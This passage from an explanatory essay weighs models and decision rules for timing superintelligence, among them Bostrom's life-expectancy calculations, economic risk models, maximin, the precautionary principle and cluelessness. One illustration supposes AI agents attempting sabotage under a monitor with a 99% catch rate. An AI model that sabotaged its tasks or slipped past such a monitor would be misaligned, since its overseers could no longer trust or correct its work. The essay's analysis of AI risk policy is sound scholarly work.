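| Remaining life without superintelligence | 40 years | Measured, roughly. World life expectancy at birth is about 73, and the median age is a little over 30 |
| Remaining life after success | 1,400 years | Extrapolated from the death rate of healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries, 0.05% to 0.08% a year |
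| Initial risk | 1% to 99% | Guessed |
| Yearly fall in risk | 0% to 99% | Guessed |
| Length of each phase of safety research | 0.3 years, 1 year, 5 years | Guessed |
| Quality of life after success | 1, 2 or 10 times today's | Guessed |
| Risk aversion | Exponents from 0.65 to 0.85 | Extrapolated from studies of how people value ordinary lifespans |
| Discount rate | 0% to 5% a year | A value judgement |

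The 40 years of remaining life is the only input that comes directly from counts, and it hardly affects the first model. If people had 50 years left, the break-even risk would still be about 96%. The 1,400 years starts from a measured death rate but assumes medicine that doesn't exist. When a reader complained that this figure was arbitrary, Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that a high risk can be compatible with a longer expected life. The guesses about the initial risk and the rate of safety progress matter most for timing, and he tries many values for them. This is honest, but it leaves the reader to choose a row and a column, and the paper has no data to show which is right.

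### Whose lives count?

All these models look only at people who are alive now. Suppose that a delay of fifty years would cut the risk of launching from 20% to 5%, and that people die at a rate of 1 in 40 a year in the meantime. For someone alive today, launching now gives $0.8\times1400=1{,}120$ expected years. With the delay, she has about a 29% chance of living to see the launch, so her expected years are

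$$28.5 + 0.2865\times0.95\times1400 \approx 410,$$

where 28.5 is the time she can expect to live during the delay. Launching now is far better for her. But if what matters is whether humanity survives the launch, the delay wins by 95% to 80%.

Both answers use the same guesses about the risk, so they differ only because of a value assumption. Bostrom calls the first way of counting the person-affecting perspective, which considers the interests of people who already exist. The impersonal perspective also considers everyone who might exist in future. Arrhenius (2009), in *Can the Person Affecting Restriction Solve the Problems in Population Ethics?*, gives the idea behind person-affecting views as a slogan, that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for someone. Extinction would be terrible for everyone it killed, but the people who would have been born later would never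 exist, so on the usual reading of the slogan none of them would be worse off.

Elliott's *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* describes conflicting intuitions about whether it matters that future people come to exist. Their lives could contain the joy, knowledge and love that make our own lives worth living, which seems a reason to care whether they happen. But if a couple decides not to have a child who would have been happy, no existing person need be worse off, and it is hard to see who could complain. Most people seem to hold some mixture of these views, which can be expressed in numbers.

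With the fifty-year delay, each living person loses about 710 expected years, but humanity's chance of surviving rises by 15 percentage points. Suppose the lives of all future generations are together worth $V$ years for each person now alive. Delay is better when $0.15V$ is more than 710, which means $V$ is more than about 4,700 years. That is equivalent to a population of eight billion, about today's size, living on Earth for the next 4,700 years. Someone who counts future people equally and expects humanity to last much longer than that should prefer the delay. Someone who gives a future life a hundredth of the weight of a present one would need to expect humanity to last about 470,000 years, which is longer than our species has existed, though much shorter than it might last.

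The guesses about risk have to change a great deal to have a comparable effect. For people alive now, a fifty-year delay that lowers the risk to 5% would not break even unless the initial risk were about 71% instead of 20%, or success brought less than about 54 years of life instead of 1,400. On the impersonal view, the delay loses only if the background risk of extinction, from causes such as war and engineered diseases, is above about 0.34% a year.

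The average also hides a conflict of interest among people alive now. The model gives everyone the same yearly chance of dying, although most of today's ten-year-olds would survive a fifty-year delay and hardly any eighty-year-olds would. Bostrom accepts that people who are old, ill or poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than people who are young and comfortable. He adds that the best launch date moves even earlier if policy gives extra weight to the worst off.

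### Objections to the paper

On LessWrong, a forum where many people who worry about AI write, the AI safety researcher Jan Kulveit objected that ordinary people want things that Bostrom's count of good years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children and a world that doesn't end. Bostrom answered that his paper discusses people's concern for their families, and that its effects roughly cancel out because grandparents who care about grandchildren favour waiting, while younger people who care about their parents favour hurrying. He conceded that a wish for the world not to end would need a separate analysis, which he hadn't done.

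This is a large gap because people alive now have that wish, and a person-affecting view that counts everything they want, not only how long and how well they live, would have to include it. One reader tested how much this matters by assuming that people would give up 10% of their own life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20% and safety progress of 10% a year, the best launch date for a purely self-interested person is after eight months, which gives her a life expectancy of 1,120 years. If she accepts 10% less, about 1,008 years, she can wait eleven years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to about 6%. Across all the combinations of risk and progress in the first version of the timing model, the same concession delayed the launch by at least four years.

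Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the paper's person-affecting stance sociopathic. He argued that any earlier generation that reasoned this way would have gambled everything on slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago. Bostrom replied that voters and governments already consider far less than his paper does, since they care little even about living people in other countries. Even if that describes politics accurately, it doesn't make the stance a good guide to policy. His better reply was that philosophers often work out what follows from one view at a time. He doesn't endorse the stance as the whole truth, but thinks it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views.

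Habryka also complained that the paper doesn't always keep to the form "if you hold this view, then". The abstract says outright that developing superintelligence is like risky surgery, and a policymaker who reads only the abstract could easily miss that the claim is conditional. The comparison also has a weakness that the formula doesn't capture. A patient chooses her own operation and risks her own life, but a launch would put everyone at risk, including people who would refuse.

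This is Haggstrom's main complaint in *Full speed ahead!*. He is a Swedish mathematician whose views on AI owe much to Bostrom's earlier work, and he is dismayed that the paper doesn't mention consent. He thinks a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone builds superintelligence. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% risk of being killed by AI in 2030 for the prospect of living to a thousand. If he is right, a planner who launched superintelligence for their benefit would be acting against their wishes.

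Another reader proposed a variation in which, instead of a 97% chance that everyone dies, a launch is certain to kill 97% of people and gives the remaining 3% their 1,400 years. The first model values these two launches equally, but most people would find the second monstrous. Bostrom answered that the model was not meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, only that launching raises life expectancy at risks up to that level. He added that people may care about unequal outcomes as well as averages, and that killing people on purpose may differ morally from allowing a technology to proceed. These replies are reasonable, but they imply that life expectancy alone can't settle the question.

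### Two models from economics

Economists have modeled the same choice using consumption instead of lifespan. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the Stanford economist Charles Jones imagines a society deciding how many years to run an AI that makes the economy grow 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. In his main example, a year of life is worth about six times what a person consumes in a year. Another year of AI raises everyone's consumption by about 10% from then on but brings a 1% chance of losing all future years. Running the AI for another year is worthwhile until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because 1% of the value of life then equals 10% of consumption.

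How long society should run the AI depends on how fast extra consumption loses its value. If each doubling of consumption adds the same amount to a person's well-being, society should run it for 40 years. By then people are about 55 times richer if they are still alive, and the chance that AI has killed them is about one in three. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, society should stop after about four and a half years, when that chance is about 4%. Economists routinely use both assumptions. They can use people's choices at ordinary incomes to estimate how fast extra consumption loses its value, but nobody has observed how much people enjoy becoming 55 times richer.

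Jones also considers an AI that lowers death rates. Bostrom notes that society should then tolerate much more risk. This is because extra years of life lose value more slowly than extra consumption does. A person who already has a house and a car gains little from a second of each, but a second decade of healthy life may be worth nearly as much as the first. Any argument for taking large risks with AI is therefore much stronger if it relies on medicine rather than wealth.

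In both of these models, delay makes people safer or at least no less safe, but Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2026) argue in *Existential Risk and Growth* that faster progress can lower total risk. In their model, the danger depends on the level of technology that a society has reached, so it is a state risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1% a year from when people can build devastating weapons until they can defend against them. A society that takes 20 years to pass through this dangerous stage faces a total risk of about 18%, compared with about 10% if it takes 10 years. Richer societies also spend more on safety, because extra consumption matters less to them and they have more to lose, so growth can bring the dangerous stage to an end. In his own 2020 version of the model, Aschenbrenner described the present as a "time of perils" of this kind.

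The argument assumes that going faster doesn't make each year much more dangerous. If passing through the stage in half the time triples the yearly risk to 3%, the total risk rises to about 26%. The argument also assumes that safety comes from wealth and technology, which faster growth would bring sooner. If safety depends instead on research that takes years regardless of the economy, a society that hurries will reach superintelligence less prepared. Speed alone does not change a pure step risk.

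These models differ mainly because they rest on different assumptions about how risk changes over time. In Jones's model risk accumulates while AI runs, in Bostrom's it falls while people wait, and in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's it depends on how quickly people get through the dangerous period. No data yet show which assumption is closest to the truth for advanced AI, and all three could hold at once for different dangers.

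### How literally should we take a rough estimate?

Holden Karnofsky, co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued in *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally* (2011) that a rough estimate deserves less weight than its size suggests. People sometimes multiplied a few guesses together and concluded that a charity did thousands of times as much good as others. Karnofsky recommended starting from what we know about how much good such projects usually do, then moving further towards the estimate the more reliable it is.

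If both the usual results and the errors follow a bell curve, there is a formula for this. Suppose projects typically do about 0 units of good, give or take 1, and somebody estimates that a new one does 10 units, give or take 3. The adjusted estimate is

$$10\times\frac{1^2}{1^2+3^2} = 1.$$

Suppose another project has an estimate of 100, give or take 30. Its adjusted figure is $100/(1+900)$, or about 0.1. The larger estimate leads to a smaller adjusted figure because such a large number is more likely to come from a mistake than from an extraordinary project.

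Following this advice, we should be suspicious of an AI launch whose expected benefit is hundreds of extra years of life per person. But this requires a view of what is usual, which for superintelligence again raises the problem of choosing a reference class. The formula also assumes a bell curve. If a few projects do vastly more good than the rest, as the eradication of smallpox did, a very high estimate is more believable than the formula allows. Karnofsky's adjustment is most useful as a warning against trusting a large number just because it is large, and it applies equally to large estimates of the harm a policy would prevent.

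James Smith and Robert Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, identified a related problem that appears even if every estimate is fair. Suppose three policies are each really worth 100, and an analyst's estimate for each is equally likely to be 10 too high or 10 too low. The estimates are right on average. But the analyst recommends the policy with the highest estimate, and there is a 7 in 8 chance that at least one of the three is too high. The winning estimate is therefore, on average,

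$$\frac{7}{8}\times110+\frac{1}{8}\times90 = 107.5,$$

although the winning policy is worth only 100. The analyst has been honest and careful, and will still be disappointed by 7.5 on average.

The curse does more damage when some estimates are rougher than others. Suppose that a slow path and a fast path are both really worth 100, but an analyst's estimate is off by 10 in either direction for the slow path and by 50 for the fast one. The fast path looks better when she estimates it at 150 and worse when she estimates it at 50, so she recommends it only when she has overestimated it. The same would happen to a slow path with very uncertain benefits. Smith and Winkler's remedy, which is similar to Karnofsky's, is to pull each estimate towards a reasonable starting point before comparing them, and to pull the rough ones further.

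It can still be worth making estimates. Scott Alexander defended invented numbers in *If It's Worth Doing, It's Worth Doing With Made-Up Statistics* (2013) because people are often worse at guessing the answer to a complicated question than at guessing its parts. Suppose a monitor watches AI agents, catches 99% of sabotage attempts and raises a false alarm on 1% of innocent tasks. When it raises an alarm, many people would conclude that the agent is almost certainly guilty. But if we guess that one task in 10,000 involves sabotage, the probability of guilt is only about 1%, because innocent tasks are so much more common. The made-up number corrects a serious mistake even if sabotage is ten times more common than we guessed, since the probability is then still only about 9%.

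The example works because every plausible guess gives an answer far from "almost certainly." Made-up numbers help much less when plausible guesses lead to different conclusions.

### Very large stakes

Expected-value estimates are least trustworthy when they multiply a tiny probability by an enormous value. Eliezer Yudkowsky named this problem Pascal's mugging in 2007, and Bostrom later wrote a dialogue about it. A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks for your wallet and promises to return tomorrow and use magical powers to give you a quadrillion days of happy life. If you think there is a one in a trillion chance that he is telling the truth, the expected value of handing over the wallet is a thousand happy days, so the calculation favors doing it. If you think the chance is smaller, he can promise more days to make up for it.

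If the probability of an AI catastrophe is 1% or 10%, worry about it doesn't rest on a tiny chance of an enormous loss, though some critics say it does. People insure their houses against much smaller risks. The criticism is fairer when someone argues for an action that would hardly change the probability. Haggstrom recalls a claim in a 2013 paper by Bostrom that lowering the risk of such a disaster by a millionth of a percentage point would be worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives, because so many people might live in the future. In 2016, Haggstrom wrote that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took that claim literally. It could be used to justify nearly any sacrifice today, and nobody can tell a policy that lowers the risk by a millionth of a percentage point from one that raises it by the same amount.

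The same thing can happen in arguments for building quickly. If success brought a million years of life instead of 1,400, the break-even risk in the first model would be 99.996%, and assuming a billion years would push it even closer to 100%. Bostrom points out that his fuller models don't behave like this. With a 3% discount rate, even an endless life is worth only about 33 undiscounted years, so replacing the 1,400 years with infinity raises the break-even risk only from 44% to about 45%.

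Limiting how much any outcome can be worth, as the discount rate does, protects people against both kinds of mugger, but it has drawbacks. At 3% a year, a year of life fifty years from now counts for about a fifth as much as a year now, so the years a child would live in old age count for very little. A limit on the value of future generations would likewise make extinction count as no worse than some large but ordinary disaster. Philosophers haven't found a rule that avoids the mugging without some drawback like these.

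### Finding the guesses that matter

When inputs are guesses, break-even analysis can show, one input at a time, how wrong a guess would have to be before the advice changed. If the goal is to maximize living people's life expectancy, launching at some point beats never launching unless the risk of extinction stays above 97%, or above 33% if success would raise remaining life expectancy to only 60 years. Most published estimates of extinction risk are far below both figures. Anyone who wants a permanent ban for the sake of people alive today therefore has to believe, as Yudkowsky and Soares do, that disaster is close to certain, or else reject the assumptions about medicine or about what matters. This conclusion doesn't require knowing the risk, but it doesn't help to choose between launching now and launching later, which is what most people in the 2026 dispute disagree about.

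Sensitivity analysis means varying the inputs across their whole plausible range, ideally several at once. Testing them separately can hide a problem, because one guess may matter only in combination with another. With an initial risk of 50% and progress of 1% a year, discounting alone changes the advice from "launch now" to "wait 29 years", and doubling the quality of life after a launch then changes it back. Whether the discount rate seems decisive therefore depends on the quality of life assumed after a launch.

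It also helps to ask how much is lost by choosing a date other than the best one. In the example with a 20% risk and progress of 10% a year, the best date is after eight months, but waiting eleven years reduces a person's expected lifespan by only a tenth and removes about two-thirds of the risk of extinction. Because the difference is so small, the optimal date shouldn't carry much weight against any consideration the model leaves out. The calculation is most useful here for showing how little is lost by waiting.

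Writing the model down also lets other people check it. The reader who tested the 10% concession recalculated Bostrom's first timing table and found an error. With a 95% risk and progress of 1% a year, the table gives a wait of 14.3 years, but the formula gives about 31.4. Nobody could have caught the mistake if Bostrom had only said that superintelligence should arrive in a decade or so.

Still, both kinds of analysis depend on someone deciding which values are plausible. If the initial risk could be anywhere from 1% to 50%, and safety research could cut it by 1% to 50% a year, then even the simplest timing model gives waits from zero to more than nine years, and further calculation cannot show which is right. A decision-maker can pick the guesses she likes best or look for a policy that would be tolerable under all of them.

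## Can a policy be chosen without probabilities?

Under deep uncertainty, nobody can defend a single set of probabilities for the possible outcomes. Economists and philosophers have proposed several rules for choosing in these cases, and the simplest way to compare them is to apply them to one example. The scores in this table are illustrative. Zero means that everyone dies, 40 is a world that never builds advanced AI, and 100 is the best available outcome.

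| If this is true | Full speed | Slow | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time buys safety | 20 | 80 | 40 |
| AI is safe anyway | 100 | 90 | 40 |
| Slowing hands the lead to a careless rival | 50 | 10 | 5 |
| AI is fatal at any speed | 0 | 0 | 40 |

In the rival row, a country that holds back doesn't prevent advanced AI, because someone else builds it badly. Rivals may race even if they all see the danger. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, finds that in a winner-takes-all race, a catastrophe that would hit every player equally doesn't affect any player's decision whether to wait. In the last row, "never" scores 40 only if the rival holds back too.

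### Four rules

Maximin means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. Here the choice depends on which rows are listed, even though the scores in each row stay the same. If the list contains only the first two rows, the worst scores are 20 for full speed, 80 for slow and 40 for never, so maximin favours slow. With the careless rival added, the worst scores are 20, 10 and 5, so it favours full speed. With the last row added too, they are 0, 0 and 5, so it favours never.

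Minimax regret means choosing the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. An option's regret is the gap between its score and the best score in the same row, or how much people would lose by not having chosen the option that suited the facts. If extra time improves safety, full speed scores 20 and slow scores 80, so full speed has a regret of 60.

| Regret if this is true | Full speed | Slow | Never |
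|---|---|---|---|
| Time buys safety | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| AI is safe anyway | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| Slowing hands the lead to a careless rival | 0 | 40 | 45 |
| AI is fatal at any speed | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 60 | 40 | 60 |

Slow wins with all four rows, and also with only the first two or three. That result looks more stable than maximin's, but changing one score can overturn it. Suppose the rival would ignore a country that had given up on AI but conquer one that was still slowly building it, and that life under this rival would be worse than extinction. If slow therefore scores −20 in the rival row, its largest regret is 70, and full speed and never tie for first at 60.

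Adding a losing option can also change the result. Suppose someone adds a crash programme that scores 80 against a careless rival and 0 in every other row. Its largest regret is 100, so it can't win. But it raises the best score in the rival row from 50 to 80, which raises slow's regret there from 40 to 70. Full speed's largest regret is still 60, so full speed now beats slow.

The equal-weights rule applies the principle of indifference: it treats every row as equally likely and selects the policy with the highest average. The averages are 42.5 for full speed, 45 for slow and about 31 for never, so the rule narrowly favors slow. Splitting the careless rival into two possible rivals, each with the original scores, changes the averages to 44, 38 and 26, and the rule then favors full speed. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024), calls the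 rule essentially arbitrary.

Maxmin expected value can be used when the decision-maker has a range of probabilities. The rule is to find each option's lowest expected value within that range, then choose the option for which this figure is highest. Suppose a government is sure that each of the four rows is at least 10% likely but can't say how to divide the remaining 60%. The lowest expected value of full speed is 10% of the sum of its scores, or 17, plus 60% of its worst score, which is 0. The same calculation gives 18 for slow and 12.5 plus 60% of 5, or 15.5, for never, so the government chooses slow. If it is sure only that each row is at least 5% likely, the figures are 8.5 for full speed, 9 for slow and 10.25 for never, so it chooses never. The rule is the same as maximin when the guaranteed minimum is zero, and the same as equal weights when it is 25%.

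*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for such pessimism. Ambiguity aversion means deciding as if the probabilities were unfavourable because nobody can state them precisely. Risk avoidance means giving bad outcomes more weight even when the probabilities are precise. Better data would weaken an ambiguity-averse person's case for caution, but a risk-avoiding person could know every probability exactly and still be cautious.

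These rules work without exact probabilities, but they need a list of possibilities and a score for every option under each one, so the guesswork goes into those instead. Leaving a possibility off the list has the same effect as giving it a probability of zero, while maximin ranks each option as though its own worst possibility were certain. Two people could sincerely follow maximin and still disagree about whether to build advanced AI, if one thinks it would be fatal however slowly it was developed and the other thinks that is science fiction.

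### The precautionary principle

People often defend the precautionary principle with maximin, the rule of choosing the policy with the best worst case. Thierer rejects the precautionary principle as a general rule for AI. *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation* (Tokson 2024) argues that governments should follow maximin when a new technology brings a nontrivial but unquantified risk of catastrophe. For AI, Tokson argues, that means meaningful regulation now. He is replying to Narayanan and Kapoor, and he points out that governments act on pandemics and climate change without exact figures.

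This argument assumes that regulation has the better worst case, an assumption that a careless rival would make false. It is most convincing for rules that hardly slow anyone down, such as the basic safety requirements of SB 1047, the California bill that Tokson calls a small step in the right direction. He also concedes that regulation would be unjustified if the benefits lost to it were likely to outweigh the harms it prevented. That is sensible but inconsistent with strict maximin, which considers only the worst outcome of each option.

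The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to say when ignoring the rest is reasonable. Sunstein recounts his opening example. Option A brings either $100 or a bullet, option B brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist, and nobody knows the probabilities. Most people would take B. Gardiner borrowed three conditions for such cases from the political philosopher John Rawls:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
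2. The people choosing care little about what they could gain beyond the worst case that the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options have outcomes that they can't accept.

He added that the threat must be realistic, which keeps out dangers like the imaginary fleet of alien warships.

For AI, the second condition is the hardest to meet. If superintelligence would prevent nearly all of the 170,000 deaths a day that Bostrom counts, a two-month delay would lead to about 10 million deaths. Someone who thinks humanity's whole future is at stake might still accept those deaths, but she couldn't claim to care little about them. The condition is easier to meet for people who doubt that superintelligence would do so much for medicine, or who expect a delay to hold back only dangerous uses of AI.

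The requirement that threats be realistic also depends on probabilities. Sunstein notes that anyone who dismisses an outcome as unrealistic has made a judgement about how likely it is. Gardiner could reply that it takes less evidence to tell a trivial chance from a serious one than to assign the chance a number. That is true, and it is enough to rule out the alien warships, but people who disagree about whether AI would be fatal at any speed disagree about whether the chance is trivial.

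Economists have long objected that only an infinitely risk-averse person would follow maximin, because it forbids trading any part of the guaranteed minimum for larger gains. Sunstein thinks this objection fails when people can't assign any probabilities, since it assumes that their choices reveal probabilities. He accepts a version of it when they can narrow the probability to a small range. If a regulator knows that the chance of a terrible outcome lies between 0.02% and 0.05%, an unqualified maximin rule could still make her give up almost anything to prevent it. Most people who argue about AI have some range in mind, and maximin would make them disregard it.

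Sunstein's best-known objection, in *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), is to strong versions of the precautionary principle, which require regulation against any possible risk, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost high. He has no quarrel with the weak version in the 1992 Rio Declaration on the environment, which holds that a lack of full certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. He objects that a strong version "forbids all courses of action, including inaction", because every option carries some risk. Long drug trials protect patients from bad drugs but also delay good ones, and a country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. In 2002 the United States was arguing over a stricter limit on arsenic in drinking water. In the worst case the existing limit might cause more than 100 deaths a year, but the stricter one would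 cost over $200 million a year, and on one disputed estimate spending that much makes people poor enough to cause as many as 30 deaths.

A strong precautionary principle would forbid building advanced AI, because it might kill everyone, and also forbid withholding it, because a rival might build it carelessly or people might die of diseases it could have helped cure.

Defenders of the principle can reply that officials neglect distant dangers and that the principle corrects this bias. Sunstein agrees that this is plausible in some settings, but officials also neglect other interests, such as those of people whom a delayed technology would have saved. A more promising reply is to limit the principle to catastrophes. Deaths from delayed cures, however many, wouldn't count, and the principle would no longer forbid everything. But this works only if just one of the choices risks catastrophe.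 People who fear a careless rival believe that slowing down could cause a catastrophe too, and to answer them a defender has to argue about which catastrophe is more likely.

Sunstein (2020), in *Maximin*, calls the rule in general "a terrible idea for regulatory policy", though attractive under certain conditions. In the 2024 essay, he wants regulators to ask how much worse the worst case is than the other bad outcomes, and what they would lose by avoiding it. Maximin would ban a technology that could bring $2 billion a year or lose $10 million, which seems foolish if society can easily bear the loss. He also imagines a society that faces 1,000 possible catastrophes of unknown probability. It could spend everything on preventing the first few and have nothing left for a serious danger with a 90% chance of happening. He warns that eliminating AI's worst cases would also mean losing extraordinary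 gains. Yet he concludes that strong protective measures are reasonable if a catastrophe is a genuine possibility, its probability is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent. He includes AI among his examples.

### When the worst case has no limit

Martin Weitzman's 2009 paper, *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, shows how ignorance can count in favour of caution. Experience teaches people little about the probability of disasters far outside it, so a forecast should give those disasters more weight than a bell curve would. Such a forecast has a fat tail, which means that the probability falls slowly as the outcomes get worse. Weitzman's result, known as the dismal theorem, is that under some common assumptions about risk aversion, a fat tail makes the expected benefit of having a little more to consume in the future infinite. Taken literally,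 this means that people should make almost any sacrifice now to be slightly better off if disaster comes.

Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, gives a simpler version in terms of expected losses. Suppose that halving people's consumption always makes things eight times as bad. If each further halving is a sixteenth as likely as the one before, the halvings add 1, then 1/2, then 1/4 to the expected loss, and the total never exceeds 2. If each is a quarter as likely, they add 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the total has no limit. In general, let $\alpha$ measure how strongly people dislike risk, and let the probability density of a very low consumption level $c$ be proportional to $c^k$, so that a smaller $k$ means a fatter tail. The expected loss is finite only if

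$$\alpha < k+2.$$

With $\alpha=2.5$ and $k=1.5$ it is finite, and with $\alpha=3.5$ and $k=1$ it is infinite. Fat tails therefore aren't enough by themselves.

Weitzman's theorem gives people who want to stop AI less support than it might seem to. Missing data fatten the tail, and a fat tail can justify spending almost any amount on caution, but Nordhaus raises two problems. First, the theorem assumes that losses become infinitely bad as consumption falls to zero. If that were true, humanity should spend $10 trillion to deflect an asteroid even if the chance of its hitting the Earth were one in $10^{1{,}000{,}000}$. People don't behave like this, and if extinction is extremely but not infinitely bad, the expected loss is no longer infinite. Second, the theorem doesn't include policies. If nobody could stop the worst asteroids, their danger would be no reason to choose one policy over another.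 A further problem for AI is that if building it and withholding it both have infinite expected losses, the difference between them is undefined, so the theorem gives no reason to prefer either.

Weitzman knew that an infinite answer was unusable. He proposed a limit based on how much people would pay to slightly reduce the risk that civilisation ends, and he acknowledged that the results then depend heavily on that limit. Weitzman (2011) later wrote that he was far more committed to the simple ideas behind his approach than to the theorem's particular form.

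The idea worth keeping is to check whether an analysis has cut off the tail too early. Nordhaus explains the check with building rules near an earthquake fault. Planners might allow for earthquakes with at least a 1% chance of happening each year and conclude that houses should stand 100 metres away. They can then repeat the calculation with cutoffs of 0.1%, 0.01% and so on. If the distance hardly changes, the rare earthquakes don't matter to the decision. If it grows to 200, 400 and 1,000 metres, the rare ones determine it. The check matters less for AI than for climate, because most published estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe aren't in the far tail, and a 10% risk would dominate most calculations without any theorem.

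### When neither option is better

Anyone who rejects these pessimistic rules still has to decide how to act on a range of probabilities. In *Cluelessness*, the philosopher Hilary Greaves asks what people should do when they can't tell which of two actions would have better consequences, and she separates a harmless version of the problem from a troubling one.

In the harmless version, someone considers helping an old woman across the road. Helping her will delay other people by a few seconds, which will change who meets whom and which children they conceive, and one of the descendants might be a murderous dictator. But not helping could lead to a dictator in the same way. These possibilities are symmetric, so they cancel out in expectation, and the woman's safe crossing remains as the reason to help. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness.

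Complex cluelessness arises when people have good reasons on both sides that differ in kind and don't simply cancel out. Hilary Greaves gives the example of a charity that distributes bednets against malaria. The nets save children's lives, but they also affect population growth, and there are serious arguments for seeing that effect as good or as bad. Nobody knows how to weigh these arguments, and we have no grounds for treating them as equal. Choosing a pace for AI development raises the same problem, because slowing down gives more time for safety research but may let a careless rival get ahead, and these are different kinds of consideration.

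To see what this does to a decision, suppose that a government gives a 40% probability to "AI is safe anyway" and 10% to "AI is fatal at any speed". It has to divide the other 50% between "time buys safety" and "careless rival", and can say only that the rival's share is between 10% and 40%. The expected values are:

| Probability of a careless rival | Full speed | Slow | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
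| 10% | 53 | 69 | 36.5 |
| 26% | 57.8 | 57.8 | 30.9 |
| 40% | 62 | 48 | 26 |

Slow is better if the rival's probability is below 26%, and full speed is better if it is above. Over the whole range, neither is better than the other. They aren't equally good either. If they were, adding one point to slow in every row would make it the better choice, but here slow would still be worse at the 40% end. (A follower of maxmin expected value would choose full speed, whose lowest value is 53 against 48 for slow. Pessimism doesn't always mean going slowly.)

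Greaves considers three rules for such cases. Under the permissive rule, people may choose any option unless another is better at every probability in the range. The government may then choose full speed or slow, but not never, which is worse than both at every probability. Under the restrictive rule, people may choose an option only if no other is better at any probability in the range, which here rules out all three. Under the third rule, it is indeterminate whether full speed or slow is permissible. Greaves tentatively thinks this rule best explains why such decisions feel uncomfortable. If both options were allowed, she thinks, people should be as relaxed as someone choosing between two identical bales of hay.

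A sceptic can say that a rational person should settle on a single probability and act on it. A government that settled on 25% would choose slow, by 58.5 to 57.5. Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, takes the related view that complex cluelessness means having fragile credences, which new evidence could easily move. On this view the government has an answer but should expect to change its mind. Greaves accepts that the sceptic may be right, and also notes that choosing a job, having children and going to war often have the same structure, yet most people manage to decide without feeling paralysed.

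The two views largely agree in practice. Both imply that a government at 25% should be willing to pay for better information about rivals, and that neither side in the dispute should call the other's choice irrational. They differ over whether the government must act on a one-point advantage.

Calling a policy justified can mean that it is a reasonable choice or that it is the only reasonable choice, and the difference matters when the range of probabilities is wide. In the example, slowing down and full speed are both reasonable, so neither is the only reasonable choice. To show that a policy is unreasonable, a critic has to show that some alternative is better across the whole range, as a critic of "never" can. Critics may therefore be right that nobody has proved the case for a slowdown, but this doesn't make a slowdown wrong or full speed the correct choice. Other considerations can then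 decide the matter, such as whether the people who bear the risk have agreed to it.

The permissive rule has a serious weakness when a government can change its mind. The government might slow down for two years and lose its lead, then switch to full speed before the safety research has produced useful results. Each decision could be permissible when made, but the result might be worse than keeping to either policy. A government that uses the rule therefore has to take its earlier choices into account.

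### Plans that work in many futures

Robust decision making, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed for problems such as long-term water planning, starts from a proposed plan instead of a forecast. Analysts run the plan through a model of many possible futures, often thousands, and look for the ones where it fails. They then change the plan to deal with the failures and test it again. They consider probabilities only at the end, when they have an easier question to answer than a forecaster does. The government in the example needs to know only whether the probability of a careless rival is above or below 26%.

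In the payoff table, the slow policy scores badly if there is a careless rival, so an analyst might propose going slowly but speeding up if a rival comes close. Suppose this scores 75 if time buys safety, 85 if AI is safe anyway, 40 if there is a careless rival and 0 if AI is fatal at any speed. Compared with the slow policy, it loses five points in each of the first two rows and gains 30 in the third. It still scores 0 in the last row, so the analyst might add a rule to stop if tests reveal a danger that nobody knows how to control.

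Sarma and colleagues recommend that governments treat forecasts as a source of scenarios to prepare for, much as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing on its probability. They also recommend setting triggers for reassessment in advance, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own, or AI carrying out more than half of AI research. They add that people who accept the same forecast can still make different choices, because a government official and a venture capitalist may weigh security against innovation differently.

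A flexible plan works only if someone notices that the rival is close or that the tests look bad, and does so in time to respond. If AI gives no warning before it becomes dangerous, a plan to stop when danger appears is no better than building at full speed in the scenario where stopping matters most. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that if the shortest forecasts are right, much of the preparation they describe may come too late. Analysts also still have to choose which futures to test and how bad a result counts as failure.

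Toby Ord objected in 2026 to plans that minimise regret, though he was discussing how people choose projects when they don't know how soon advanced AI will arrive. Some avoid five-year projects because they imagine how foolish they would feel if AI made the work obsolete after two. He argues that feeling like a "chump" isn't the same as having made the wrong decision. The chance that AI arrives first might halve a long project's expected value, but the project would still be the better choice if it would otherwise do ten times as much good as a short one.

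Minimax regret avoids this mistake. Suppose the long project is worth 100, or nothing if AI arrives first, and the short one is worth 10 either way. The long project's largest regret is 10 and the short one's is 90, so minimax regret also favours the long project. But it would still do so if AI were 99% likely to arrive first, when the long project's expected value would be 1 and the short one's 10. The same problem arises with the payoff table. If a government learned that a careless rival was 70% likely and each of the other rows 10% likely, full speed would have an expected value of 47 against 24 for slow, but minimax regret would still favour slow. The rule makes sense for someone who knows nothing about the probabilities, but becomes harder to defend as they learn more.

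Ord recommends that society spread its bets, with some people preparing for advanced AI next year and others building institutions that will take a decade. That is good advice for research and for government departments, which can do many things at once, but it helps less with the largest decision, whether to build superintelligence, because the world can't both build it and withhold it.

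## Is more learned by going ahead or by waiting?

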